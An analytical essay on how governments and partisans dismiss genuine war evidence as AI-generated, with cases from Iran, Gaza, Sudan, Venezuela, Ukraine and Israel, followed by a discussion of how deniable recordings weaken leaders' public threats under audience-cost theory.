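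Alt News had shown where the photograph was taken, and Human Rights Watch used satellite images to work out when the graves were dug. The satellite images came from Planet Labs, a commercial operator, not from Iran. An image from 1 March, less than 24 hours after the strike, showed workers preparing the soil in one plot of the cemetery. By 4 March the plot had rows of freshly dug graves. Aerial pictures published on 2 March showed at least 100 new grave sites. Human Rights Watch published its findings on 7 March, five days after Araghchi's post.

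This established that the photograph was authentic, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm that all 100 graves held victims of the school strike. The caption was also wrong. The Minab prosecutor said in April that the dead included 120 pupils, 73 boys and 47 girls. IranWire reported that officials had insisted until the end of the funeral that it was a girls' school, and people then wondered why boys had been there. Amnesty International explained that boys and girls both attended and had lessons on separate floors, but by then the official story had given sceptics a real contradiction to cite.

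The changing death toll caused similar trouble. State-linked media first reported 40 dead, an education official gave 149 the next day, and by 4 March the figure was 168. Counts normally rise while rescuers are digging, and many of these bodies were unrecognisable. In April, after DNA tests, the prosecutor reduced the total to 156, but Iran's footballers still wore pins marked "#168" when they arrived at the World Cup in June.

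Airwars spent months matching names to independent sources and has identified at least 157 of the dead, including 123 children. AP reported that the group put the full toll between 157 and 168, so the higher official figure may be correct. Although the exact toll is uncertain, there is no reasonable doubt that the strike killed more than a hundred children.

### What the governments said about responsibility

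Iran immediately blamed the United States and Israel. The Israeli military told Human Rights Watch on 3 March that after an initial examination it was "not aware" of any Israeli strikes in the area. At a briefing the next day, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the Pentagon was investigating and that the United States never targeted civilians. At the same briefing, the most senior American general pointed to a part of a map that included Minab while describing American operations along the coast.

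The physical evidence pointed towards the United States. Human Rights Watch found small, round entry holes in the roofs of several buildings in the compound, which suggested precision-guided weapons rather than a stray rocket. Video released by Iranian state media appeared to show American Tomahawk missiles, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. Iran had an interest in blaming the United States, but the video was consistent with damage that outsiders could see in satellite images.

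President Trump blamed Iran for the strike, but by 11 March American journalists had learned that the US military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) noted the finding, first reported by the New York Times, that outdated targeting data had led to the strike. A US official later told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as much as seven years earlier, but that this had not reached the people who chose targets. The White House said only that the investigation was continuing and that the United States "does not target civilians".

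According to Airwars, the United States had by June acknowledged that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the naval base but had not officially admitted harming civilians. Late that month Trump said "I don't think it was us" and doubted that anyone would settle the question, because missiles had been "flying all over the place". In September *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, cited officials involved in the inquiry as saying that Washington had known within hours.

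The Pentagon kept its findings secret. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the report had been nearly finished for months. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month when an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

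Trump first suggested in July that images of the missile fragments might be AI-generated. He had already blamed Iran and said that the truth might never be known, so his denial of responsibility cannot have depended on that claim.

### The January killings and the April fake

Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, according to anlen and Alimardani. This time the Iranian government was the accused, and no state broadcaster was collecting the evidence.

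Witnesses recorded what they could. People in Shiraz sent several photographs of blood on a pavement to WITNESS, a human rights group where anlen and Alimardani work. The photographs showed only the ground because security forces might have noticed a phone held any higher. A woman in Tehran watched cleaning crews wash blood from the streets of her neighbourhood and took no pictures. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained anyone carrying footage of the protests.

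A photograph of a bloodstained pavement would be limited evidence even if everyone accepted it as authentic. It doesn't show whose blood it is or who was responsible, and without origin data a stranger may not be able to tell which city it shows. Including that data could help the police find the photographer, so witnesses had good reasons to produce anonymous, uninformative pictures, which are the easiest to call synthetic.

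State-affiliated accounts took advantage of this by dismissing authentic documentation of the protests as "AI slop", as Alimardani showed at a seminar described in *Israel-Iran-US Conflict* (Chandra, 2026). These accounts are closer to the state than the exiles who attacked the graves photograph were to Washington, but their posts are not official statements.

In April, while the war was still going on, the commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran. It had the same subject as the genuine photographs from Shiraz but was far more dramatic. Alimardani and Rigot think his aim was to justify the war, and they credit Full Fact and Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify with exposing the image.

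Such a fake can weaken the Shiraz photographs as evidence without contradicting them, because it reminds people that pictures of bloodstained Iranian streets can be made without a massacre. Whoever exposes the fake has to explain that the killings still happened, and people who see only a "false" label may miss that explanation.

Synthetic images should not discredit every kind of record. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, which covers abuses in Iran, compiled 1,350 pages on the January crackdown, including the names of victims. A relative or a burial record can confirm a name, and neither becomes less reliable when people share generated images on X.

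Alimardani and Rigot think the fake helped the government discredit all of the documentation, but they don't cite an Iranian official who used it that way. They also say the state has dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication for decades, so the fake probably gave it a new example to support that claim.

### Gaza

During the war in Gaza, Israel barred foreign reporters from entering independently, so the outside world depended on pictures taken by Palestinians and the warring parties. People on both sides of the argument about the war called authentic pictures fake.

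In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Alimardani and Rigot describe how the altered picture then circulated as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The forgery was useful only if people noticed it, so a detector that correctly flagged it would have helped the deception by seeming to support the false claim about the other images. Tal Hagin, an open-source investigator, found the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

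Critics of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation doubted that its May 2025 video of people cheering at an aid site was real. Alimardani and Rigot cite human rights organisations that documented killings of Palestinians who had come to the foundation for food. The critics could be right about the foundation even if the video was genuine, since hungry people may cheer when food arrives, whoever brings it.

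Accounts on Bluesky also accused a real person, Saeed Ismail, of being an AI creation. Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family, and he spent hours arguing that he was real. His accusers pointed to the garbled English embroidered on his blanket. Image generators often used to garble text, but garbled English is also common on cheap textiles.

In other cases, people doubted where and when a picture was taken. In July 2025 the AI chatbot Grok told users that an Associated Press photograph of a girl in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl in Iraq, and many then called the picture a lie. DW traced it to a set of eleven that the photographer took at a community kitchen in Gaza City, and found the same girl in another picture from a different angle. According to Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?*, users accused the French newspaper Libération of manipulation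 after Grok said that an AFP photograph of a starving Gazan child was taken in Yemen in 2016. News agencies can answer such claims relatively easily because they know who took a picture and have others from the same occasion, whereas the photographers in Shiraz could not safely identify themselves or release more pictures.

### Sudan

The paramilitary Rapid Support Forces captured El Fasher, the Sudanese army's last major stronghold in Darfur, in October 2025 after a siege of about eighteen months. Communications with the city were largely cut off, but some of the fighters filmed themselves killing unarmed people and posted the videos. Researchers at Yale University also identified what looked like bodies and bloodstained ground in satellite images.

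It is difficult to claim that an enemy invented a massacre when the killers themselves have published evidence of it. Hemedti, the killers' commander, acknowledged that his men had committed violations and promised an investigation. Such an admission can still protect a commander, because it treats the killings as the acts of individuals and leaves open who gave the orders.

Sudan's government and many outside investigators accuse the United Arab Emirates of arming the Rapid Support Forces, which the UAE denies. It can maintain that denial without disputing any video from El Fasher, because footage of a killing rarely shows who supplied the killer. The dispute over foreign sponsorship therefore depends on cargo flights, serial numbers and shipping records.

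The army's side has damaged its own credibility as a source of evidence. In March 2024 a member of the public used AI to make a recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. Mohamed found that people later shared it as genuine, although it had been declared synthetic, and that national television helped to spread it. The official accounts of the Sovereign Council, the army-led governing body, also shared an AI-generated video of Jebel Marra, a mountain region in Darfur. Opponents can cite these episodes to cast doubt on genuine footage of atrocities when the same institutions publish it.

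AI was nonetheless a small part of the problem in the first year of Sudan's war, the period Mohamed studied. Most of the false material she describes was either text or real pictures shown in the wrong context.

### A new outcome or new wording?

AI changed the outcome of these disputes only if some government or public acted differently because people could call the evidence AI-generated, rather than just "staged" or "old footage". There is little sign of this at Minab. Guardian Nigeria reported that some users accused the Iranian authorities of staging the tragedy. Others said that the ruins were in Peshawar or the graves in Indonesia, or blamed a misfired Iranian rocket. All these claims circulated within days of the strike, and none depended on image generators, so people who wanted to reject the evidence had plenty of other reasons to give.

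Official decisions seem to have depended even less on authenticating images. The American inquiry reached its preliminary finding within two weeks, using records that no outsider could call synthetic. The Pentagon then kept the full report secret, so Trump could still say in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible. Publishing the report would have done far more to end the dispute than authenticating another photograph.

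Governments also claimed that evidence was AI-generated less often than their supporters did. In these cases, Trump was the only national leader to raise the possibility of AI, and he did not assert it. Other official replies were more traditional. Officials said that an investigation was under way, that the military was not aware of any strikes, or that the other side was to blame. A government can leave definite claims of fakery to partisans, who lose little if their claims turn out to be wrong, as the exiles' claims did within a week.

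The case that AI has made denial easier to sustain is stronger. Before image generators, the person who doctored the Al Shifa photograph would have needed some skill at retouching. During the Iran war, X users posted fabricated forensic "heatmaps" to support their claims that authentic photographs from a Tehran bomb site were fake. The photographer, Erfan Kouchari, replied by posting his unedited pictures, but wrote that he didn't expect even these to convince his accusers. These examples don't show how many people changed their minds, but such fabrications do make more work for those who have to prove that a picture is real.

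AI probably matters most when there is little genuine evidence and the people who recorded it have to stay anonymous, as in Shiraz. Faking those photographs in 2010 would have required at least a pavement and something that looked like blood, whereas now a written prompt is enough. But the Iranian state had already limited the evidence by older means. It had frightened witnesses, searched their phones and washed the streets, and it had no picture to deny from the woman in Tehran who put her phone away.

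## Denied strikes, troop movements and leaders' words

On 2 September 2025 President Trump said that American forces had destroyed a boat carrying drugs from Venezuela and killed eleven members of a gang, Tren de Aragua. He posted a video of the strike on Truth Social, and the Defense Department posted one on X. The United States wanted people to believe the footage because it hoped to frighten other traffickers, but Venezuela's government called it fake.

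### The Venezuelan boat

Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, replied the same day that Washington's proof was "a video with AI (thus proven)". Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump’s Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI* reports that he then posted text apparently copied from Google's chatbot Gemini. According to that text, AI generation was "highly likely" because the explosion looked like a simplified animation, the water looked stylised, and the frame carried an unfamiliar watermark and the word "UNCLASSIFIED". That word is a poor clue, since the US military stamps it on much of the footage it releases.

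When X users asked Grok about the video, it also cited the explosion and the water. It then said it was uncertain, wrongly claiming that the Defense Department had released no footage, when the department had posted the video on X. Chatbots can produce fluent reasons like these without properly examining the file.

Reuters checked the video with a manipulation detector and found no sign of tampering, but said it was still verifying the footage, according to the script in Atlas News' *X006-VENEZUELA ATAQUE LANCHA ESTADOS UNIDOS* (2025). One clean result on a copy from social media could not settle much, and a sign of tampering might not have either. Daren Dhoray, a cybersecurity expert in Trinidad, told Guardian Media that a detector might flag a real video if somebody had passed it through an AI tool, and that outsiders did not have the original.

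The better evidence came from the coastal town of San Juan de Unare, where relatives and neighbours confirmed to journalists from El Pitazo, an independent Venezuelan outlet, that eleven men had died. Eight were from the town and three from communities nearby. They had left on the night of 1 September in a 12-metre boat with four 200-horsepower engines. Families posted names, photographs and tributes online. A forger would find it harder to fake the disappearance of eleven men from one stretch of coast, and their neighbours' mourning, than an explosion at sea.

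Caracas could have made the same enquiries within days, and it eventually did. Its interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, at first held several positions at once. On his television show on 3 September, he displayed images of the boat captioned "Reasonable doubts" but also argued that the video was "actually evidence against them" because Washington was confessing to murder (Atlas News, *J006-VENEZUELA REACCIONES DIOSDADO CABELLO SOBRE LANCHA*, 2025). He also told state television that the footage appeared to be AI-generated and, according to Latin Times (2025), called the incident "fake news" on 4 September.

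By 11 September he had accepted that the deaths were real. Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges* quotes him as saying that Venezuela had investigated, that families wanted their missing relatives back, and that none of the dead were traffickers or gang members. This position served Caracas better, because a real strike allowed Venezuela to accuse Washington of murder rather than only of lying.

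Even so, Cabello kept attacking the footage, complaining that its 29 seconds combined eight takes and showed different boats, according to Guardian Media. But denying that the strike happened no longer served his government. At the end of November the president of the National Assembly, Jorge Rodríguez, met relatives of people killed in American boat strikes and announced an inquiry, as The Star's *Venezuelan parliament suspends session on US attacks investigation* (2025) reported. By then the United States had carried out at least 21 such strikes, killing at least 83 people.

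The two governments still disagreed about who the dead men were, which a video of a boat exploding could not show. AP later identified four men killed in the campaign and gathered details about at least five others. In its article, archived by Airwars, residents and relatives said the men had been running drugs but were not "narco-terrorists". If that is right, both governments had described the men wrongly.

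### Deployments that leave many traces

Moving an army leaves far more evidence than sinking a boat. Troops need trains, fuel, tents and field hospitals, which commercial satellites can photograph for weeks. Residents film the convoys, soldiers use their phones, and radio operators on the other side listen in. Later there may be prisoners and funerals. Most of these traces come from independent sources, so a government that calls one video fake still has to explain the rest of the evidence.

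Governments therefore tend to dispute who the troops are or why they have come. When Russian soldiers without insignia took over Crimea in 2014, Putin called them local self-defence forces and said anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop. The next month he admitted that Russian servicemen had been there. In early 2022, while the United States was publishing intelligence about Russia's plans, Russia acknowledged that it had troops near Ukraine but said they were on exercises.

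Russia and North Korea denied a real deployment of North Korean troops in 2024. That October, South Korea's intelligence service announced that Russian ships had carried about 1,500 North Korean soldiers to Vladivostok, and it released satellite pictures. Ukraine published a video that appeared to show North Koreans collecting Russian equipment. The Kremlin's spokesman had already dismissed talk of such a deployment as "fake news", and a North Korean diplomat at the United Nations called it a groundless rumour. Neither denial blamed AI, though South Korea had used AI facial recognition software to identify a North Korean missile technician near the front.

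Putin soon backed away from the denial. When a journalist asked him about the satellite pictures later that month, he answered that if there were images, they must reflect something. In January 2025 Ukraine captured two wounded North Koreans and said that one carried a Russian military identity card in another man's name. Russia and North Korea acknowledged the deployment that April, while celebrating the soldiers' part in driving Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region. As in Venezuela, the accused gave up the denial once the truth was useful to them. By then, other governments had believed for months that the deployment was real.

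### One man at a road sign

A government can more plausibly dispute whether a few people stood in a particular place. On 21 November 2025 Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have captured all of Kupyansk, a town in north-eastern Ukraine. Three weeks later President Zelenskyy posted a video of himself beside the town's entrance sign.

Russian media suggested that Zelensky had filmed his Kupiansk video earlier or that it was a deepfake. They circulated footage of him in a Kyiv studio as supposed proof that he had used a green screen. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads fakes about Zelensky’s visit to Kupiansk* traced the footage to a video published in June 2022 about the making of a hologram for European technology festivals. Russian accounts had already used the same footage to claim that he had fled Ukraine.

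Outsiders could check where Zelenskyy had stood. According to StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, investigators matched the scene to the town's southern entrance and estimated that the nearest Russian positions were about 1.15 kilometres away. Nasha Niva's *Two Ukrainians went to the stella in Kupyansk* reported that two women then went to the same sign and posted their own video. The women were hardly neutral, but their video did not come from the president's office.

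Putin joined in on 19 December. He tried to discredit the footage by claiming that drones made the town impossible to approach, according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 19, 2025* (2025) by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that maps the war daily. Ukraine's state-backed United24 Media quotes him as saying that the sign stands about a kilometre from the city: "Why stand on the doorstep? Come into the house." The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because the sign's position matters only if Zelenskyy reached it.

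The remark about the doorstep is the better argument, because an authentic video of a president at the edge of a town does not show who holds the centre. The institute judged that Ukraine had retaken a significant part of Kupyansk, but it relied on much more than this video, including evidence of Ukrainian counterattacks.

When Moscow claimed another town nearby, a Ukrainian officer filmed himself walking through it, and Russians called the video AI-generated too, according to RFE/RL's *'Not AI': Ukraine Fights To Debunk Russia's Battlefield Claims*.

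### Russia's invented advances

By the following summer, Russian units were using AI to make videos showing their soldiers in towns they had not taken. In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, a study for the Institute for the Study of War, Bern (2026) identified 35 suspected examples and classed ten as AI-altered with high confidence. At the end of August, Ukraine still controlled most of the settlements that Russian sources had used such footage to claim.

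Investigators usually check battlefield videos by geolocation, matching the buildings and roads in them to satellite images. But a video can pass this check if the scenery is genuine and only the soldier holding a flag is fake. Sources in Ukraine's military command told BBC News Ukraine that Russian units use AI to "draw" soldiers into footage of places they claim to have captured, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026).

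Some of the fakes were crude. In July a video supposedly showed a Russian soldier near the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz. A researcher cited by The Insider compared the video with a satellite image and calculated that the soldier was three metres wide. The soldier also vanished from the frame. A week later Russia's Defence Ministry announced that its forces had taken the village, while Ukraine's General Staff said they were still about ten kilometres away.

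The ministry itself circulated another video, which showed a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillya. Ruslan Leviev of the Conflict Intelligence Team, an investigative group, pointed out that the flag suddenly seems to attach itself to the pole by its opposite edge. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report from 9 November, Ukrainian troops still held lines in the city nearly three weeks after Putin announced its fall. Katola's *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (2026) recounts that less than a week after that report, a Russian blogger posted a clip of an artillery strike in Druzhkivka, which the institute also cited as AI-doctored.

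These fakes damage Russia's genuine claims. Suppose Russian units always post a flag video when they take a town, and also post one for half the towns they fail to take. A flag video is then only twice as likely if the town has fallen as if it hasn't, so it is weak evidence even when a real soldier is holding a real flag. A post from 14 August claimed that Russian troops still held several settlements that Ukraine had just liberated. Detection software flagged the scenes from six of them as AI-altered with high confidence. Analysts geolocated footage from five others, but a viewer who knew about the six had little reason to trust the rest.

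Even authentic flag videos can mislead. Ukrainian officers say Russian soldiers sometimes slip into the outskirts of a village in pairs, film themselves with a flag and die soon afterwards. Such a video proves that the soldiers were briefly there, but not that Russia controls the village.

Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian outlets and analysts unsympathetic to Moscow, but Russians who support the war have also complained. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 27, 2026* (2026) noted that bloggers had criticised inflated claims of advances for months before the AI videos became common. In July a pro-war channel wrote about the role of AI in reports to the Defence Ministry. These critics had no obvious reason to invent a problem that embarrassed their own army.

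It is less clear whom the fakes were meant to deceive. Bern describes them as part of a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable, and points to early July. Putin met commanders on 3 July and claimed large advances in Kostyantynivka, and at least four suspect flag videos appeared that day and the next. His aide Yuri Ushakov said that Putin stressed the capture of the town in a call with Trump on 4 July. Nothing in this account shows that Trump saw the videos or believed the claim.

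Bern's colleague Daniel Mealie told the Financial Times that individual combat units had made the videos on their own initiative, though he too thought the videos served the wider campaign. Russian generals may therefore be the first people deceived. One of the newspaper's sources described officers boasting to superiors, all the way up to Putin, about capturing a settlement while the troops were already retreating. Headquarters then ordered units to advance from places they did not hold. In early December the military analyst Rob Lee said that Russia had removed a regimental commander in the Dobropillya area, reportedly for passing off AI-altered videos as evidence of advances.

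### Netanyahu's proofs of life

A leader can no longer reliably end a rumour by contradicting it on camera, as Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, found in March 2026.

During the second week of the war with Iran, people online began to claim that Netanyahu was dead. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), a timeline for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes how ordinary events helped the rumour spread. Two American envoys cancelled a visit to Israel, and Netanyahu missed a military meeting on 11 March. Someone also posted an apparently AI-generated video of him lying on rubble. Iranian state media aired the rumours, according to CP24's *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (2026). On 15 March Iran's state news agency reported that the Revolutionary Guards had vowed to kill him if he was still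 alive, which sustained the doubt without asserting that he was dead.

The dispute over video began on 12 March, when Netanyahu gave his first press briefing of the war by video link. Users shared a blurry still in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers, a common error in older AI-generated pictures. They concluded that the briefing was synthetic and that he must be dead. Fact-checkers said the apparent extra finger was the bulge of his palm. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, that users nonetheless got a reply from Grok on 13 March that the hand "clearly shows six fingers".

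On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café outside Jerusalem. He ordered coffee, joked about the rumours and held up both hands. Viewers now objected that the coffee should have spilled, that his pocket seemed to jump, and that the till showed the year 2024. According to NDTV, Grok generated a reply to a user saying it was "100% sure" the video was a deepfake, partly on the grounds that nobody had reported any such event.

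This video received more expert attention than almost any other clip of the war. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and PolitiFact matched the beams and shelves to an earlier video of the interior. Reuters verified the place and the date, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1495*. GetReal Security, which Hany Farid cofounded, found no sign of AI, and three teams of experts working through WITNESS found no significant evidence of it. The teams attributed odd pixels around the coffee cup to the sharp colour contrast between the cup and his jacket, and thought that a phone's portrait mode probably explained the blurred background and smooth skin. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from their analysis of the videos but established that the till showed 2026.

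On 16 March he posted a video of himself outdoors, talking to members of the public. Viewers noticed that his ring seemed to disappear in some frames, probably because of compression. X's Community Notes, which lets users correct misleading posts, attached a warning that called the footage fake.

The next day Netanyahu appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and they joked about having five fingers on each hand. NDTV reported that Grok labelled this "satirical AI-generated content" mocking the proof-of-life videos Netanyahu had posted, including the one from the café. Two days earlier Grok had flatly labelled the café video a deepfake.

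Netanyahu met foreign reporters in person on 19 March and told them, "I am alive — and you are all witnesses," according to The Forward's *‘I’m alive!’: Netanyahu speaks in-person amid ongoing online rumors claiming he’s dead*. Until then, his office had distributed videos of his visits while journalists had little access to him, as Reuters noted in The News' *Netanyahu shares video from cafe to dispel death rumours* (2026). At the news conference, he did not control the evidence because rival organisations recorded him with their own cameras, and a hoax would have needed all of them to cooperate.

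The rumours persisted the next day, according to Deccan Herald's *'First of all, I just want to say I’m alive'* (2026). Chowdhury concludes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him, but the evidence for this is thin. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. This count doesn't separate believers from people who were joking or rebutting the claim, or show whether anyone changed their mind after a particular video. No government is known to have acted on the belief that he was dead, and Washington could send its ambassador to see him.

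Sceptics had some reason to distrust videos from the Israeli side. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had found that an Israeli-backed campaign used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), researcher Alberto Fittarelli comments that the risk "cuts both ways". The campaign made suspicion of the café video easier to sustain, though it was not evidence that the video was fake.

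### The Taurus recording

In March 2024, Germany could have falsely dismissed a genuine recording as fake, but it did not. On 1 March, Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, published a recording of a 19 February conversation between senior German air force officers. *Wiretapping Scandal Hits German Armed Forces* (Jasiński, 2024) explains that they had discussed how Ukraine might use Taurus, a German cruise missile, to attack the Kerch Strait bridge, which links Russia to Crimea. Chancellor Olaf Scholz was publicly refusing to send the missile.

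Moscow wanted people to believe the recording, and the German government could easily check it by asking the officers. DW's *Germany confirms leak of Bundeswehr Ukraine war talks* (2024) reported that the defence ministry confirmed the next day that someone had intercepted an air force conversation, but said it could not be certain whether anyone had altered the version circulating online. On 3 March the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, accused Russia of waging an "information war", according to DW's *Germany slams Russia for 'information war' after spy leak* (2024). He objected to the interception and publication but did not dispute what the officers had said.

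The confirmation ended the argument about authenticity within a day, and Germans went on to argue about military security and the missile. A denial might have seemed attractive, since the source was hostile and had a long record of deception. Berlin may have decided against it because several officers knew the truth, opposition politicians were already talking about an inquiry, and Moscow might have held more recordings with which to expose a lie. It may also have expected candour to make Germany's later denials more credible.

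A government can also admit that a recording is partly genuine. In March 2014 someone posted a recording on YouTube in which Turkey's foreign minister, its intelligence chief and other officials discussed a possible military operation in Syria. The foreign ministry acknowledged the meeting but called the recording partly manipulated, and Turkey blocked YouTube. Such an answer lets officials disown any sentence that causes trouble. Germany's caveat about possible alterations could have served the same purpose, but the German ministry did not use it to dispute anything in particular.

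### How few cases there are

There are few documented cases of a national government dismissing a genuine recording of its leader as AI-generated, and none from late 2026 is clear. The closest is a dispute in India. Deccan Chronicle's *Audio Clip Row* (2026) reported that in October the chief minister of Maharashtra, Devendra Fadnavis, ordered a forensic investigation of an audio clip that had set his coalition partners against each other. No one has established whether the clip is authentic, and no foreign government was involved. Mubarak Ardol's false denial in Sudan is better documented, but he was a politician in a civil war, not the leader of a state in conflict with another state.

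The shortage may mean that governments seldom try this, perhaps because silence is safer and too many people hear what a leader says. It may also arise because researchers can list a denial as false only after somebody has shown that the recording was genuine. If a government disowns a real recording and nobody can prove it genuine, it still counts as disputed or fake.

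## What deniable evidence does to threats and promises between states

When leaders threaten or reassure another government during a crisis, they send what Jervis called signals, which insincere leaders can send too. A government that would never fight for an island can gain by sounding ready to, and one preparing an attack can gain by sounding peaceful.

Because states can gain from such lies, honest governments are hard to believe, and this can lead to wars that nobody wanted, as Yoder explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026). A rival that underestimates how hard a state would fight may refuse concessions that it would rather make than go to war. A rival that mistakes a harmless state for a hostile one may arm against it or attack first. To be believed, a government has to do something that a liar in its position would lose too much by doing. Yoder points out that an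 honest government need not lose anything by doing it.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. She can sink costs by spending money now, for example on mobilising troops. The money is gone whether or not she fights, so a leader who cares little about the dispute probably won't spend it. Or she can tie her hands by making it costly to back down later. A public threat, for example, requires little spending, but she suffers audience costs at home if she doesn't follow through.

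In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed tying one's hands, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Introduction: Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. In a well-known illustration, two drivers speed towards each other, and one throws her steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, so she can no longer swerve. A leader who could later persuade her public that her threat was a deepfake would still be able to back down, so the threat would not tie her hands.

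Fearon modeled each method as a game. When each side responds as well as it can to the other, leaders in these models never bluff. They also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war, because a leader may then have to fight over something she would otherwise have conceded. Fearon admitted that real leaders do not always follow the logic that rules out bluffing in his models.

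Generative AI affects the two methods differently. A real mobilisation leaves so many traces that a rival with its own satellites hardly needs anyone else's video. But tied hands depend on what people at home believe their leader said and did, and most of them can judge this only from recordings and news reports.

### When a threat binds

Suppose a leader has publicly threatened to fight unless a neighbour withdraws its troops, and the troops stay. Let *a* be the cost to her of backing down, and *c* the net cost of fighting, which is what the war would cost her minus what she expects to gain from it. Let *q* be the probability that the public accepts that she really made the threat. If people don't accept this, she can retreat without paying *a*. Her expected cost of retreating is therefore *q* times *a*, and she fights if

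q × a > c

With *a* = 10 and *c* = 6, the threat binds when nobody doubts she made it, because *q* is then 1 and she would lose 10 by retreating. If *q* is 0.5, she would lose only 5 on average, which is less than *c*, so she backs down. The threat stops binding once *q* drops to 0.6. A rival who can work out that she will back down will ignore the threat from the start.

*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) uses a simpler model without *q*. One leader demands something from another, who can concede or resist. If the second leader resists, the first must fight or accept a domestic penalty for backing down. When that penalty is worse than war, the second leader believes the threat and concedes unless the prize is worth fighting for.

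Adding *q* assumes that the leader escapes the whole penalty if people doubt the recording, although in reality they might punish her for the confusion or for lying about it. It also assumes that the rival estimates *q* and *a* much as she does. The most doubtful assumption is that *q* could fall as low as 0.5. A president who threatens war on live television, in front of reporters and legislators, can't plausibly call the speech a deepfake a week later. She might disown a leaked tape or a post from an account that somebody could have hacked, but a rival would notice that she had chosen a channel she could disown.

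People may more easily doubt that the other side did what the leader had warned against. Most threats are conditional, such as a threat to strike if a government uses poison gas. Let *r* be the probability that the public accepts that the gas attack happened. If people judge the two questions separately, the leader's expected cost of retreating becomes *q* × *r* × *a*. With *q* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.7, that cost is 5.6 and the threat fails, even though neither doubt alone would have made it fail.

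Evidence of the gas attack would probably consist of videos from anonymous phones, which are easy to call fake. Both governments might want the videos doubted, because the attacker would avoid punishment and the leader who made the threat would avoid a war. Even before AI, leaders had plenty of excuses for not carrying out a threat. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) lists several, including that the opponent's action was not of the type the threat covered, or that a mild measure such as a boycott had already fulfilled the threat.

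### Do voters punish empty threats?

All this matters only if the audience cost, *a*, is large. Tomz measured it in a 2004 survey of 1,127 American adults, who read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Half read that the US president stayed out, and half read that he threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The invader won in both versions. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 33% of the others. The audience cost was therefore 16 percentage points.

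Leaders also have to expect this reaction, so Tomz and three students gave a similar story to British members of parliament (MPs) in 2006. Of the 27 MPs who read about an empty threat, 59% thought most voters would disapprove, compared with only 15% of the 20 who read that the prime minister stayed out. The samples are small, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 66 points, but the MPs clearly expected more disapproval for an empty threat than for staying out.

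Historical evidence offers the theory less support. Snyder and Borghard searched the histories of crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any sign that audience costs had mattered. Leaders avoided threats that would commit them, warning instead of unspecified "grave consequences" and leaving themselves loopholes. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether the leader had kept her word, and the study found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader said anything.

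The historian Marc Trachtenberg was also sceptical in a 2012 article on audience costs in past crises. According to a reply by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, he argued that opponents ignored such commitments even when leaders made them, and that other factors explained the outcomes better. Slantchev objects that some of this criticism concerns the link between democracy and audience costs, which he says the theory does not cover. The British MPs were divided on that link too. Asked who was more likely to lose power after backing down, 46% chose a democratic leader and 32% a dictator. Some pointed out that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong.

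Defenders of the theory can answer that audience costs rarely appear in the historical record because leaders who fear them avoid empty threats. Tomz turned to experiments for this reason. But survey participants have just read about the threat and have little else to judge the president by. Real voters also have party loyalties and views on the war, and they have months to forget the threat.

Evidence from individual cases is mixed. Albert Wolf, a political scientist, thinks audience costs were critical to the fall of the Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert, who failed to deliver on his threats in the 2006 Lebanon war. But Wolf also notes that Americans largely approved when President Obama did not enforce his "red line" against Syria's use of chemical weapons.

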